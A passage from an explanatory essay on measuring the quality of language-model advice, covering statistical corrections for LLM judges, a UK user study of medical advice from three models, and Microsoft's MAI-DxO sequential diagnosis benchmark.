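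A bad judge can make the margin wider than it would be with no judge at all. If the judge were wrong about a quarter of the replies, equally often in each direction, the margin would be 5.0 points. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, so a judge that adds nothing has little effect. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites evidence that PPI can also do badly with very few expert labels, and the paper's software reports no result with fewer than 15.

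The corrected estimate is exactly unbiased, but its margin of 3.6 points isn't guaranteed, because it relies on a normal approximation that is usually, but not always, good at this sample size. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation but gives a margin of about 16 points when applied to both samples, because it ignores how rarely the judge and the expert disagree. Applied to the expert labels alone, it gives 6.8 points, so a developer who insists on this kind of guarantee is better off without the judge.

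People already use corrections like this. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tests one on a public benchmark and on a live comparison of two versions of a product, with human labels as the reference. But the correction is only as good as those labels. If the people treated as experts are users who like flattery, PPI will adjust the judge's average score to match theirs.

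### The correction doesn't travel either

A developer might want to collect the expert labels in medicine, where experts agree more, and use the correction on personal advice. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a related method that can stay unbiased even when the share of good replies differs between the labelled sample and the test sample. It essentially assumes that the judge's approval rate for good replies is the same in both samples, and that its approval rate for bad replies is too.

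For a move from medicine to personal advice, this is the old problem again. Suppose the judge approves 97% of good replies in both domains, but 40% of bad replies about health and 70% of bad replies about work and family, where warmth is easier to mistake for wisdom. If half the replies about work and family are good, the judge approves 83.5% of them. Correcting that with the error rates from medicine gives

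$$\frac{0.835 - 0.40}{0.97 - 0.40} \approx 76\%$$

when the truth is 50%. To discover the mistake, the developer would need a few hundred expert labels on advice about work and family.

### What happens when people use the advice

These methods all measure the model's reply. But a person also has to tell the model what is wrong, then understand the reply and act on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how much is lost in these steps.

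Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. Bean and colleagues then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to one of three language models or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 responses.

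Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

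The transcripts show where the answers disappeared. This table gives the percentage of cases in which each model named a relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| In conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |

About 26 points were lost before the model mentioned anything relevant, and at least another 34 were lost between the model's mention and the participant's final answer. The model with the lowest score alone had the highest score in conversation, though the margins of about 6 points on the second row overlap.

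Part of the first loss came from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that users gave incomplete information at the start of 16 and added to it later in only 7 of those. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the same terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

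The second loss has a less obvious cause, which is that users were barely better than chance at telling the models' good suggestions from the bad. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct, and left users to choose among them. Users' final lists were 38.7% correct.

Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper tests to see whether a developer could have predicted this. They first gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams on the same conditions, and found that scores above 80% sometimes went with success rates below 20% among users. They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results for each scenario had no relationship with how real users did. This is a reason to be cautious about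 any benchmark with simulated users, including the new ones for mental health.

Satisfaction was no better as a guide. Although nobody had set out to flatter them, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes. They had done no better than the control group on one measure and worse on the other.

The study's data come from the autumn of 2024, and all three models are long out of date. Newer models respond with more questions and have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues expect them to do better on benchmarks but leave open whether users would benefit. The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. The doctors also edited the scenarios until the right answer was unambiguous. That works for deciding whether someone needs an ambulance, but editing the message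 about the mother until every adviser agreed would remove what makes it difficult.

### A diagnosis without a patient

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that appears to show the opposite. Its system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very difficult cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

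In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system starts with a short case summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. At each turn it can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the *gatekeeper*, answers using the full case file. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one, so that the system can't infer from a missing result that the test was pointless. A judge model then scores the final diagnosis against the true one from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

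MAI-DxO directs a language model to act as a panel of doctors who propose and challenge diagnoses. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the study's preprint, found that this raised the accuracy of models from several companies by 11 percentage points on average. The study used hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than 300 of them according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). For a random sample of that size, Hoeffding's margin is just under 8 points, so chance can't explain a gap of 47 points. The comparison with ordinary care is less certain because, as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out, the physicians weren't specialists working together, as they might be on cases this hard.

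The two studies don't contradict each other, because they test different steps between a case and a person.

| Step | HealthBench | Nori and colleagues | Bean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model obtains the facts it needs | No, the conversation is already written | Yes, from a gatekeeper with the full file | Yes, from a member of the public |
| The model finds a good answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
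| The person understands it and decides | No | No | Yes, in an imagined situation |
| The person acts on the decision | No | No | No |
| The person is better off than without the advice | No | No | No |

Microsoft's test is harder than Bean and colleagues' direct test in one respect, because the model has to work out what to ask. A model with that skill might have recovered some of the details that participants left out. But unlike the gatekeeper, the user with the sick mother might forget a symptom, misunderstand a question, get tired of answering or prefer not to say how much money is left.

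The last row needs real patients and a comparison group. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish patient outcomes and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. Such a study can check many diagnoses against later tests, but there is no such test for the decision about leaving work.
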